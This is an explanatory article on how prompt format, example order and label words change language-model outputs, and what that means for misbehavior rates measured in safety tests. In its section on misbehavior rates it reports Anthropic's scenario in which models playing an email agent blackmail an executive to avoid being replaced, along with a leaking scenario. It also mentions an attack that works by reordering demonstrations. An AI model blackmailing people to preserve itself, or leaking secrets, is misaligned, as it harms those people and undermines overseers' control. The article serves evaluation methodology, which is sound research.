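# How Prompt Formatting and Example Order Change Language Model Outputs, and What That Means for Measured Misbehavior Rates

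## What a prompt format is and how a misbehavior rate is measured

A language model is a program that continues text, and the text a person gives it is the prompt. Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's output to change when someone changes the wording or layout of the prompt but not its meaning. Two prompts with the same question and the same facts can lead to different answers even if they differ only in a colon, a capital letter, a blank line or the order of some examples. Most research on prompt sensitivity concerns tests of accuracy. But safety researchers also publish figures for how often a model does something harmful or deceptive in a test scenario, and someone has to choose the wording and layout of that scenario too.

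### Base models and post-trained models

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) explain in *Calibrate Before Use* that a model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until there is a paragraph. If the program always picks the most probable token, the same prompt should give the same paragraph every time. If it instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, each run can come out differently, which is why a test can report a rate.

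A base model is a language model trained only to make these predictions. In training, it receives the opening of a document (a book, a news article, some code, a forum thread) and learns to predict the rest. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model receives the beginning of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he has secretly been pursuing himself. It continues the story to an ending in which David writes a lukewarm reference, although nobody asked it for an ending.

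Requests work less well. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that if the company's GPT-3 model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well produce similar requests about climate change or the big bang. Those requests are a reasonable prediction of what comes next, since the original request could easily come from a list of exercises.

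Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early version. People wrote examples of the responses they wanted and ranked several of the model's outputs, and OpenAI used both to adjust GPT-3. Raters preferred the outputs of an adjusted model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. They also preferred the adjusted models to GPT-3 even when its prompt began with a prefix meant to make it follow instructions.

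Post-training uses dialogues between a user and an assistant, which developers wrap in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The model's ordinary interface later applies this template automatically. A base model has no default template, so to get an answer from it, a user has to write a document in which the answer is the natural continuation. Marks and colleagues note that Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that the most probable continuation was another helpful reply.

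### The parts of a few-shot prompt

Those fourteen conversations made up a few-shot prompt, meaning one that contains a small number of solved examples. Zhao and colleagues use a much shorter one to have a model sort film reviews:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The next token ought to be "Positive". Here is the same prompt in another layout:

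```
INPUT - Subpar acting.
SENTIMENT - Negative

INPUT - Beautiful film.
SENTIMENT - Positive

INPUT - Amazing.
SENTIMENT -
```

A human reader would take both to ask for the same thing, which makes them equivalent formats. The pieces that an experimenter can vary are these:

| Part | In the example | A change that leaves the task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The remarks about films | None; new remarks make a new test |
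| Demonstrations | The two solved reviews | Two other solved reviews |
| Order | "Subpar acting" comes first | "Beautiful film" comes first |
| Label words | "Negative", "Positive" | "Bad", "Good" |
| Format | Field names, colons, capitals, line breaks | The second layout above |

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, call the unsolved item at the end the query. They use "in-context learning" for a model's ability to answer the query correctly by using the demonstrations, without any change to the model itself. Zhao and colleagues count new label words as a new format, whereas the table treats the two separately. The separation is useful because a label word has its own meaning and frequency in ordinary text, and a dash has much less of either.

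Four separators, three styles of capitals and three kinds of spacing are enough to give one prompt 36 equivalent formats. Changes to format or example order sometimes have large effects. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, reordering the demonstrations in a sentiment prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy from 54% to 93%. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which numbering the answer options instead of lettering them reversed the ranking of four models.

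### Turning output into a score

A model outputs a set of probabilities or a stretch of text, and researchers have several ways of turning either one into a grade.

In log-likelihood scoring the model writes nothing. The researcher lists the permitted answers, works out how probable the model makes each one as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the most probable as the model's answer. For an answer $y$ made of $\ell$ tokens, after a prompt $x$, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) gives the quantity as

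$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}),$$

together with a version that divides by $\ell$, because each extra token can only lower the sum. The division can change the answer. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.25, and another is two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The sums are −1.39 and −1.61, so the short option wins. Per token the figures are −1.39 and −0.80, and the long one wins. The method also returns an answer however little probability the listed options have. If a model puts 2% on "Positive", 1% on "Negative" and the other 97% on something else, such as a line break, the record still reads "Positive". And it needs access to the probabilities, which is why *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* uses it only for models with public weights and grades the closed ones on text they generate.

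Text matching compares the model's written answer with an answer key. Zhao and colleagues used it for questions such as which airline a traveler had named, and counted only exact matches. A strict rule like this can mark a right answer wrong. In an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the key has "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model writes "the FBI". Looser rules accept some wrong answers.

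A judge model is a second language model that grades the first model's responses. Hua and colleagues give the judge the question, the correct answer and the response, and ask it whether the response means the same as the correct answer. Tests of misbehavior have no answer key, so the judge instead gets a description of the behavior to look for.

### What a misbehavior rate counts

The best-known misbehavior rate comes from a test that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published in 2025. It covered 16 post-trained models from several developers. The model plays "Alex", an AI agent that oversees email at a fictional company and has been told to serve American interests. The prompt contains the company's emails as structured text. They reveal that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to have Alex replaced by a system with opposite goals, and that he is having an affair. The researchers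 closed off gentler options by writing that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive and the board were out of reach.

One sample is one response to this prompt. Thomson, in *Prism*, a 2026 study of how the test works, includes a description of the mechanics in a public reimplementation. The prompt describes an email tool, but no such tool runs; the model produces a single completion, and any email it "sends" is a passage of text inside that completion. Anthropic collected 100 samples per model. Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the help of some fixed string-matching rules, then classified each one as blackmail or not. The misbehavior rate is the number of positive verdicts $k$ over the number of samples $n$:

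$$\hat{r} = \frac{k}{n} = \frac{96}{100} \quad \text{for Claude Opus 4.}$$

So the 96% is a share of runs of one prompt, not of real deployments, where Anthropic knew of no such case. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised the prompt to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often, then tested other developers' models on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash also reached 96%, GPT-4.1 80% and GPT-4o 15%. Llama 4 Maverick had a rate of zero until a small addition to the prompt raised it to 12%.

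Some changes to the prompt should change the misbehavior rate because they change the story. With neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. With the threat but without the conflict, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero. A change in the rate is puzzling when only the formatting has changed, because the story is still the same.

The usual error bars do not account for changes in the prompt's layout. A standard 95% interval (Wilson's) for 96 out of 100 is about 90% to 98%, and describes how the result might vary with another hundred samples from the same prompt. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, use the same kind of interval for newer scenarios, with 20 runs per model and GPT-5.5 as the judge, and they warn that it leaves out the judge's own errors.

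Reruns of the 2025 scenarios give some idea of how much such details can change the measured rate. Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, the reimplementation that Thomson studied, reports ten-sample results beside the original figures. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 90% of runs, close to the original figure, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 30%, compared with 65% originally. In a related scenario about leaking secrets, Opus 4 misbehaved in all ten runs, where Anthropic had found a rate of 57%. If the true rate were 57%, this would happen in only about one in 280 sets of ten runs, so something other than luck probably differed. One possible difference is the judge, which is Claude Sonnet 4 by default in this version. *From 8B to Frontier* (2026), which ran the same code on 22 models with 100 runs per condition, used yet another judge, GPT-4o.

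The 96% rate no longer describes current Claude models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. According to the post, Anthropic now believes that the behavior came largely from the pre-trained model and that post-training failed to discourage it. Anthropic had earlier wondered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded it. If the behavior did come largely from the pre-trained model, the natural next step is to run the scenario on the base model and measure how often it blackmails.

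### Writing the scenario down for a base model

That step requires decisions that the chat template had made for everyone. Anthropic's scenario, as Inspect Evals implements it, consists of a system message and a user message. A base model needs a single document. Its author must decide what sort of document it is (a transcript, a server log, a short story) and what to call the speakers: "Human" and "Assistant", "User" and "AI", or simply "Alex". Something has to separate one email from the next, perhaps a row of dashes, perhaps a blank line or two. Even an email header leaves room for choice:

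```
From: Kyle Johnson
Date: 2025-06-12
Subject: Transition at 5pm
```

```
FROM - Kyle Johnson | 12 June 2025 | Transition at 5pm
```

The format also determines where the prompt ends and the model starts writing. The document might stop after the name "Alex" and a colon, after the first words of a private note, or after an empty "To:" line, which makes the model almost certain to write an email. Because a base model can go on to write the other characters' replies, the experimenter also needs a rule for where the response stops.

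Researchers who compare base and post-trained models have already faced this problem. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) has models fill in a decision at the end of a dialogue. Its main comparison gives base models plain text and post-trained models their chat template, but it also swaps the formats and then tries 14 further wordings. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) avoided open-ended writing. They had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 4,174 scenarios from source material on AI safety, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. They averaged results over eight prompt formats, which combined four small variations, such as "Response:" for "Answer:", with both orders of the two actions. One of their base models, trained on ordinary unfiltered web text, chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on one set of questions.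 They had also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in the last stage of its training so that the layout would be familiar. This is a neat solution, but choosing blackmail from two options is quite different from writing a threat unprompted.

Let $r(f)$ be the true misbehavior rate for one base model and one scenario in format $f$, meaning the rate that endless sampling would approach. If $r(f)$ is nearly the same for all equivalent formats, any one of them will do, and the result describes the model. But if $r(f)$ is 5% with dashes and 60% with blank lines, a researcher who tried only one layout would publish one of those numbers, with a narrow error bar, as the model's misbehavior rate, even though the number also depends on the choice of layout.

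There are at least three views on why prompt format matters. One is that the sensitivity is a real property of models, so a new layout or order of examples changes the answer itself. Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity comes from rigid scoring methods, which mark the same answer right in one format and wrong in another. A third view is that a base model should respond differently to different formats, because layout is evidence about what kind of document it is continuing.

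## The view that example order and label words decide the answer

Few-shot prompts give the clearest evidence that prompt sensitivity is a real property of models. An experimenter can reorder the examples without adding, removing or changing a word, so if the model's answers change, missing or extra information cannot be the reason.

### Four film reviews in every order

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Half are labeled Positive and half Negative, so guessing scores about 50%. The researchers drew ten sets of four labeled reviews and tried each set in every possible order on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The jump from 54% to 93% in the previous section comes from this experiment, and it took the model from near chance to near the best systems of the time. Swapping in four different reviews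 often changed accuracy no more than reordering the same four.

Order mattered even with two demonstrations. The model scored 88.5% when a Negative review came before a Positive one, and 51.3% when the same two reviews were reversed. Adding demonstrations did not reliably help. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 of them, and on a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one.

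GPT-3 2.7B is very weak by current standards, and nobody should expect a 39-point swing from a 2026 model. The experiment still matters because Zhao and colleagues then asked what the bad orders had in common, and most later work starts from their answer.

### Three biases toward particular answers

The model favored certain answers largely regardless of the review it was given. One such bias is majority label bias, a preference for whichever answer occurs most often among the demonstrations. It also appears outside sentiment tasks. On factual questions, such as where a person was born, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the demonstrations, though a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. The same bias explains the drop in accuracy from no demonstrations to one, because the model often repeated the single label it had seen.

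Recency bias is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the majority answer among the examples. After three Positive reviews and then one Negative, the model answered Negative nearly 90% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of each, a model that answers Negative 90% of the time cannot score above 60%, even if it can tell good reviews from bad ones. On the factual questions, the model repeated the first demonstrated answer 8.5% too often and the last one 16.1% too often.

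Common token bias comes from the label words themselves, so reordering the examples would not remove it. A model favors words that were frequent in its training text. On the topic task, where all 14 topics were equally common, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 labels, a label's frequency on the web correlated at 0.67 with how often the model chose it.

According to Zhao and colleagues, all three biases usually shift the model's probabilities toward one answer on nearly every input. In their example, a prompt made GPT-3 call many Negative reviews Positive. Log-likelihood scoring picks Positive whenever its share of the probability exceeds 50%. With a cutoff of 68%, the same probabilities would have given the right answer 94% of the time. So the model could tell the two kinds of review apart in most cases, but the prompt had made the probability of Positive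 too high for both.

A misbehavior rate from sampled responses is more sensitive to such a shift, because sampling has no cutoff. If a new order raises the probability of a bad answer from 10% to 25%, log-likelihood scoring still selects the good answer, but the sampled rate becomes two and a half times as high.

### Contextual calibration

If the error is a shift, one can measure it and take it out. Zhao and colleagues call their method contextual calibration, and it needs no labeled data:

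1. Keep the prompt exactly as it is, with the same demonstrations in the same order, but replace the test review with something empty, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label, rescaled so that the labels add up to one. An unbiased model ought to give 50% Positive and 50% Negative. With the two-review prompt from the previous section, GPT-3 gave 61.8% Positive.
3. For each real review, divide each label's probability by the probability that the same label had for "N/A", and choose the label with the larger result.

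In symbols, with $\hat{p}_y$ for the probability of label $y$ on the real input and $\hat{p}^{\,\mathrm{cf}}_y$ for its probability on the content-free one, the answer is the label with the largest

$$\hat{q}_y = \frac{\hat{p}_y}{\hat{p}^{\,\mathrm{cf}}_y}.$$

Suppose the model gives a real review 58% Positive:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the review | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
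| First divided by second | 0.94 | 1.10 |

The raw answer is Positive and the calibrated answer is Negative. The model gives the input a 58% score for Positive, which is lower than the 61.8% it gives "N/A", an input with no content. With two labels, dividing by the "N/A" scores is equivalent to raising the cutoff for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. The 61.8% figure applies to only one prompt, so any change to the demonstrations, their order or the format requires running "N/A" again. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this takes a lot of computation in systems that pick new demonstrations for every query, and aims to avoid it.

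With four demonstrations on SST-2, calibration raised the small GPT-3's average accuracy from 59.1% to 79.9%. The 175-billion-parameter version already scored 93.6% there and had little room to improve. But on a harder task, judging whether one statement follows from another, the large model averaged 45.2%, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points between sets of demonstrations. Calibration raised the average to 60.7% and cut the standard deviation to 6.7 points. The largest gains in average accuracy were about 30 points.

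The correction's results depend on the choice of empty input. In a one-demonstration test on SST-2, accuracy was 74.2% with "N/A", 69.1% with the word "the", and 79.0% with an average over three empty inputs. The correction also requires knowing what the model should answer when there is nothing to judge. For film reviews, an even split is a fair guess, but in a blackmail scenario, an empty inbox gives no reason to expect any particular rate.

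### Good orders do not carry over between models

With two labels, calibration only moves the cutoff between them. It cannot change how the model ranks the reviews from least to most positive, so if a bad example order also scrambles that ranking, calibration will not fix that part of the damage.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) took four reviews, two Positive and two Negative, and tested all 24 orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. In most of the orders that failed, the model predicted one label far too often, as Zhao and colleagues describe. When Lu and colleagues applied contextual calibration to two-review prompts on the largest GPT-2, average accuracy rose a lot, but the variation between prompts stayed high. Their result does not settle whether order affects more than the cutoff between labels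 or "N/A" is a poor guide to where that cutoff should go.

An order that works well on one model can work poorly on another. One order scored 88.7% on the GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on the version with 0.8 billion. They also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy on each model and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two models rank the orders identically, and 0 would mean that their rankings are unrelated. The correlation between GPT-3 2.7B and GPT-3 175B was 0.05.

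This is hard to explain by recency alone. If every model just favored the last label, the pattern of labels should predict which orders do well. Two Positives and two Negatives can form six patterns, and Lu and colleagues found none that was reliably good across models. Researchers usually compare models on a single shared prompt, so part of any difference between two models may come from the example order suiting one better than the other.

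Size helped on some tasks. Over the orders that Lu and colleagues tried, GPT-3 175B averaged 93.9% on SST-2 with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. On a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, the same model averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3. (For cost reasons, they ran this model on only two sets of demonstrations with 12 orders each.)

### Choosing an order by entropy

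With a large pool of solved examples, one could try every order and keep the best, but then few-shot prompting would lose its point. Lu and colleagues found a way to choose without any extra examples. They give the model each of the 24 prompts and let it go on writing, which produces new reviews in the same style, with labels. They throw the labels away, since these may be wrong, and pool the reviews into a probing set. Then they have the model classify the whole probing set under each order and look at how evenly the predictions fall. If $p_m^v$ is the share of the probing set that receives label $v$ under order $m$, the score is the entropy

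$$\text{GlobalE}_m = -\sum_{v} p_m^v \log p_m^v .$$

If the model labels 90% of the reviews Positive under an order, that order scores 0.33. An order that produces an even split scores 0.69, the maximum for two labels. They keep the four highest-scoring orders. A variant, LocalE, instead averages the entropy of the model's probabilities on each review, which penalizes orders that make the model overconfident.

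Across eleven tasks, GlobalE improved accuracy by a relative 13% and LocalE by 9.6%. For the 0.8-billion-parameter GPT-2 on SST-2, average accuracy rose from 74.5% over all orders to 84.8% over the chosen orders, and the standard deviation fell from 10.3 points to 4.1. The four best orders, selected using the correct answers, averaged 88.9%.

The method would be hard to apply to misbehavior. It favors orders that spread predictions evenly across the possible answers, which is sensible when the true answers are roughly balanced. When one answer is rare, as blackmail should be, the method would favor the wrong orders. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) lists two further limits of such methods. They generally need a fixed list of possible labels, which a freely written email does not have, and the number of possible orders grows rapidly, from 24 with four demonstrations to 40,320 with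 eight.

### What the label words contribute

The order of the examples determines which label comes last, but the choice of label words can reduce accuracy more than any reordering. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, short descriptions of an animal to label "dog" or "cat". Without demonstrations, the models that Liu checked got 90% to 100% right. With eight demonstrations that all carried the label "cat", no model labeled more than 12% of the dogs correctly, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were mixed. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog" and zero when all eight were "cat".

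Eight "cat" labels in a row are decent evidence that the answer is always "cat", and Liu grants that a model inferring the likely task would conclude this. So Liu also labeled the demonstrations with a mixture of five meaningless words (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb). The four models in this test put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that a model treats the demonstrated labels as the complete list of permitted answers. That description seems right, though a human reading the same prompt might well write "foo" too. On the "cat" prompts, a gap of 40 points remained after calibration.

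Post-trained models behaved the same way when Liu gave them the prompt as plain text. Wrapping the prompt in the chat template cut the gap to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the benefit varied across model families. Comparisons between a base model on plain text and a post-trained model in its chat template therefore call for caution, because the template alone can change how strongly the demonstrations influence the answer.

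The ordinary meaning of the label words also affects the answer. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, swapped "POS" and "NEG" in every demonstration, so that good reviews carried the negative label. With eight demonstrations on SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy against the true sentiment fell from 92.5% to 47.4%. A model that ignored the swap would have stayed near 92%, and one that fully adopted it would have dropped to around 8%. Llama followed the demonstrations on about half the reviews and the usual meaning of the words on the other half. Across eight tasks, its accuracy averaged 79.3% with correct labels and 52.8% with swapped ones.

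*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the number of tokens in a label also biases models, and that calibration methods designed for single-token labels do not correct for this bias.

Changing a label from "Positive" to "Good" changes how common the word is, how long it is and how the model interprets it. An effect from changing label words is therefore weaker evidence of pure sensitivity to form than an effect from changing example order.

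### Order effects in newer models

Most of the dramatic figures for the effect of example order come from models that are now at least five years old. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect again on 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano. To separate the effect of order from the effect of which demonstrations were chosen, they drew ten sets of demonstrations for each task and ran each set in the same ten orders, giving a ten-by-ten grid of accuracies on 500 test questions. The standard deviation along a row shows how much accuracy varies with order for a fixed set, and the standard deviation down a column shows how much it varies with the set for a fixed order.

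Overall, these averaged 1.97 percentage points for order and 2.25 for selection, so changing all the demonstrations mattered only about 14% more than shuffling them. The two effects were closest in size on classification tasks. On mathematics problems, where the model writes out its answer, selection mattered 46% more than order. Larger models generally varied less, but Llama 3 8B varied more with order (2.8 points) than the 1B version (1.8). GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order than to selection.

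A standard deviation of two points is much smaller than the 10.7 points Lu and colleagues found for GPT-3 2.7B on SST-2. If accuracies follow a bell curve, a two-point standard deviation means ten random orders would typically span about six points. Better models probably explain part of the gap between the two results. But Li and colleagues also used longer prompts, with 8 to 28 demonstrations, and included no task with only two labels, where a bias toward one label can ruin the score. Their study doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

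The older finding that good orders don't transfer did hold up. Li and colleagues could find a near-optimal order by trying up to 128 orders on a separate set of solved questions, but the best order for one set of math problems did no better than a random order on another set.

Other recent results also suggest modest average effects. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports that shuffling the demonstrations in simple classification and regression tasks made the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, vary with a standard deviation of about 11% of its mean. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that bias from the position of material in a prompt is pronounced in models below 32 billion parameters and almost absent in models that reason at length before they answer. That study concerns position in general, so the order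 of demonstrations might have a different effect. The result for reasoning models also offers little reassurance about tests of base models, which answer directly.

Average accuracy can hide large changes in individual answers, though. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept the demonstrations in order and moved the whole block to different places in the prompt. Putting the block at the very start worked best, raising accuracy by up to 6 points. Putting it at the end of the user's message changed more than 30% of the predictions on question-answering tasks, but accuracy barely moved because similar numbers of answers became right and wrong. The worst order can also be much worse than the average one. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, built an attack on LLaMA-3 that only reorders the demonstrations, and it succeeded nearly 80% of the time. To counter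 such attacks, they train a second network to find harmful orders and train the language model to withstand them.

### Longer prompts and reasoning tasks

Modern models accept prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, and for classification this seems to weaken the effect of order. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that long prompts are less sensitive to random shuffling than short ones. But grouping the examples by label still lowered accuracy.

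Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, report the opposite trend for reasoning tasks. Their demonstrations contain worked solutions as well as answers. They ran five random orders of the same demonstrations and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. The deviation stayed low on classification but grew on mathematics as they added demonstrations. They suggest that the model learns a method as it reads the worked solutions, that abrupt changes of topic disrupt this learning, and that a longer random sequence contains more such changes.

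They then repeated the measurement with a fresh set of demonstrations, and there the growth looks weaker. These are the standard deviations in percentage points for the original worked solutions, where the longest prompts had 128 demonstrations for the Qwen3 models and 90 for the others:

| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
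| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

With only five orders, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, so none of these increases is reliable on its own, though three of the four rows end higher than they began. The safest reading is that order effects on reasoning tasks are usually small, with Llama-3.1-8B a clear exception, and do not shrink with more demonstrations.

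When Chung and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B model-written solutions as demonstrations, keeping only those with wrong final answers, its accuracy with 32 demonstrations rose from 22% to 36%. The standard deviation across orders fell from 8.1 points to 1.1. Order apparently matters most when the demonstrations are in a style the model has trouble following.

They also built a method that orders demonstrations so that each leads smoothly to the next. On geometry problems with 64 demonstrations, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 75.4% to 80.8%. To test whether smoothness was the cause, they made a second order that kept related problems close together but made the transitions between them abrupt. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-5.2 scored 7.7 points lower on geometry with the abrupt order than with the smooth one. With 128, the gap was 0.6 points, which fits poorly with the idea that order matters more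 as prompts grow. On number theory, the gap widened slightly, from 2.4 points to 3.2.

Despite this work, testing several orders is still optional in practice. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (November 2026), a benchmark study on judging whether one sentence follows from another, cites the finding that order affects performance but treats order as out of scope.

### The attention heads that produce and cancel recency

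Researchers have partly traced recency to attention heads, small components of a model that gather information from earlier positions in the text. Each head divides a fixed amount of attention among those positions, so giving more to one leaves less for the others.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters sort sentences into two classes with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". As Qwen3-4B processes the demonstrations, it stores each sentence's class at the label that follows the sentence. When the model reaches the query, about ninety "reader" heads attend to labels whose stored class matches the query's and copy those labels toward the output. These heads attend more to later labels. All else equal, the last label in the prompt gets roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times the attention weight of the first.

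Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, suppress whichever label came most recently. The researchers replaced the output of these heads with its average value and measured the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. The margin nearly tripled, rising by 1.39 units, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads from the same layers. But the model then favored whichever label came last. So the brakes lower the model's confidence in the right answer but keep its answers roughly independent of label order.

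The balance holds on average but often fails on single prompts. Shuffling twelve demonstrations left the mean margin unchanged, but on half of the prompts it moved the margin by more than one unit, which changes the odds between the two labels by a factor of more than 2.7. An accuracy test averages over hundreds of questions, so much of this variation cancels out. A misbehavior rate often comes from one scenario in one layout, so the shift remains in the measured rate.

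If one group of attention heads restrains another, that might also explain why good example orders do not carry over between models. When the restraint is slightly too weak in one model and slightly too strong in another, the same order would help the first and hurt the second. Gao and Gao did not test this, but they did find that the heads in each role differ from model to model, and that three heads account for most of the order effect in one of the three models. It is unclear what determines the strength of the restraint. The researchers predicted that extra training on long prompts would increase it, but the training made no difference.

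The evidence covers only short sentences sorted into two classes, a very different task from that of an agent reading a company's email. In the one post-trained model tested, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, the heads identified in the base model still matched queries to labels. Post-training had changed the strength of the components' effects but left the components in place.

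## The view that separators, casing and spacing change what models do

Replacing a colon with a dash in a prompt leaves the examples, their order and every word unchanged. If that changes the output, it is an even clearer case of sensitivity to form than an effect of reordering the examples, which at least changes which one comes last. The best-known evidence comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which kept the examples and their order fixed for each task and varied only the layout.

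### A grammar for prompt formats

To generate many layouts of one prompt, Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar. Its basic unit is a field, made up of a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. A format joins several fields with a spacer. Here are two formats for the same task:

```
Passage: {text}
Answer: {text}
```

```
PASSAGE - {text} , ANSWER - {text}
```

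Multiple-choice prompts also have list markers, which combine a numbering style with a wrapper. These are the main pieces that the grammar can change:

| Piece | Some of the allowed values |
|---|---|
| Casing of field names | As written, Title Case, UPPER CASE, lower case |
| Separator after a name | Colon, double colon, dash, tab, line break |
| Spacer between fields | Space, comma, line break, semicolon and line break |
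| Numbering of options | 1, A, a, I, i |
| Wrapper around the number | (A), A., A), [A] |

Two formats are equivalent under the grammar if they have the same fields, with the same names, in the same arrangement. Changing "Passage" to "Text" breaks the equivalence, because Sclar and colleagues wanted to avoid disputes about whether two words mean the same thing. Changes must also be consistent, so if the original prompt uses one separator throughout, every instance of it must change the same way. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction and the demonstrated answers must change to match. Further rules exclude odd combinations, such as a line break after each field name when the fields themselves share a line.

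The definition is strict but has two weaknesses. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the allowed pieces, such as the double colon, are rare in human writing. Changing the numbering style also changes the answer the model has to give, for example from "B" to "II", so it is partly a change of label words. The cleanest evidence comes from changes to casing, separators and spacing.

### Searching for the best and worst format

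Sclar and colleagues measure sensitivity by the spread. If $a(p_i)$ is a model's accuracy on a task in format $p_i$, then over $n$ equivalent formats

$$\text{spread} = \max_i a(p_i) - \min_i a(p_i).$$

Testing more formats can raise the spread but never lower it. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Spreads are therefore comparable only when they come from similar numbers of formats.

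Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 runs for a single task. Most of those runs would go to formats that score in the middle, which don't affect the spread. Sclar and colleagues' program, FormatSpread, avoids this with Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among competing options.

Suppose there are three formats, and the original prompt scored 60%. FormatSpread begins by assuming that each format is somewhere around 60% accurate and tests them in small batches. Say that each has had one batch of 20 questions:

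| Format | Correct | Estimated accuracy | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 14 of 20 | 66% | 61% |
| Dash | 11 of 20 | 57% | 65% |
| Line break | 6 of 20 | 42% | 44% |

The estimate combines the starting assumption with the results. Since 20 questions leave a lot of uncertainty, the program draws a random value for each format from the range of accuracies that are still plausible. The dash happens to get the highest draw, so it gets the next batch. If the model answers 9 of those 20 correctly, the estimate for the dash falls to 52%, and the dash will get the highest draw less often. The line-break format rarely gets the highest draw, so the program tests it on few questions. Each draw comes from a $\text{Beta}(\alpha + S,\ \beta + N - S)$ distribution, where $S$ is the number of correct answers out of $N$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ encode the starting assumption (7.5 and 5 in this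 example).

The method uses half of its budget to look for the best format and the other half to look for the worst. In the second half, it keeps the results from the first and gives each new batch of questions to the format with the lowest draw. With a budget of 51,200 answers across 320 formats, it came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the questions evenly came within 4 points.

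### How far accuracy moved

The main experiment used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with 10 random formats for each. The models were LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon-7B and its instruction-trained version, and GPT-3.5. The median spread was 7.5 points. For every LLaMA-2 setting, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points. The largest spread was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B.

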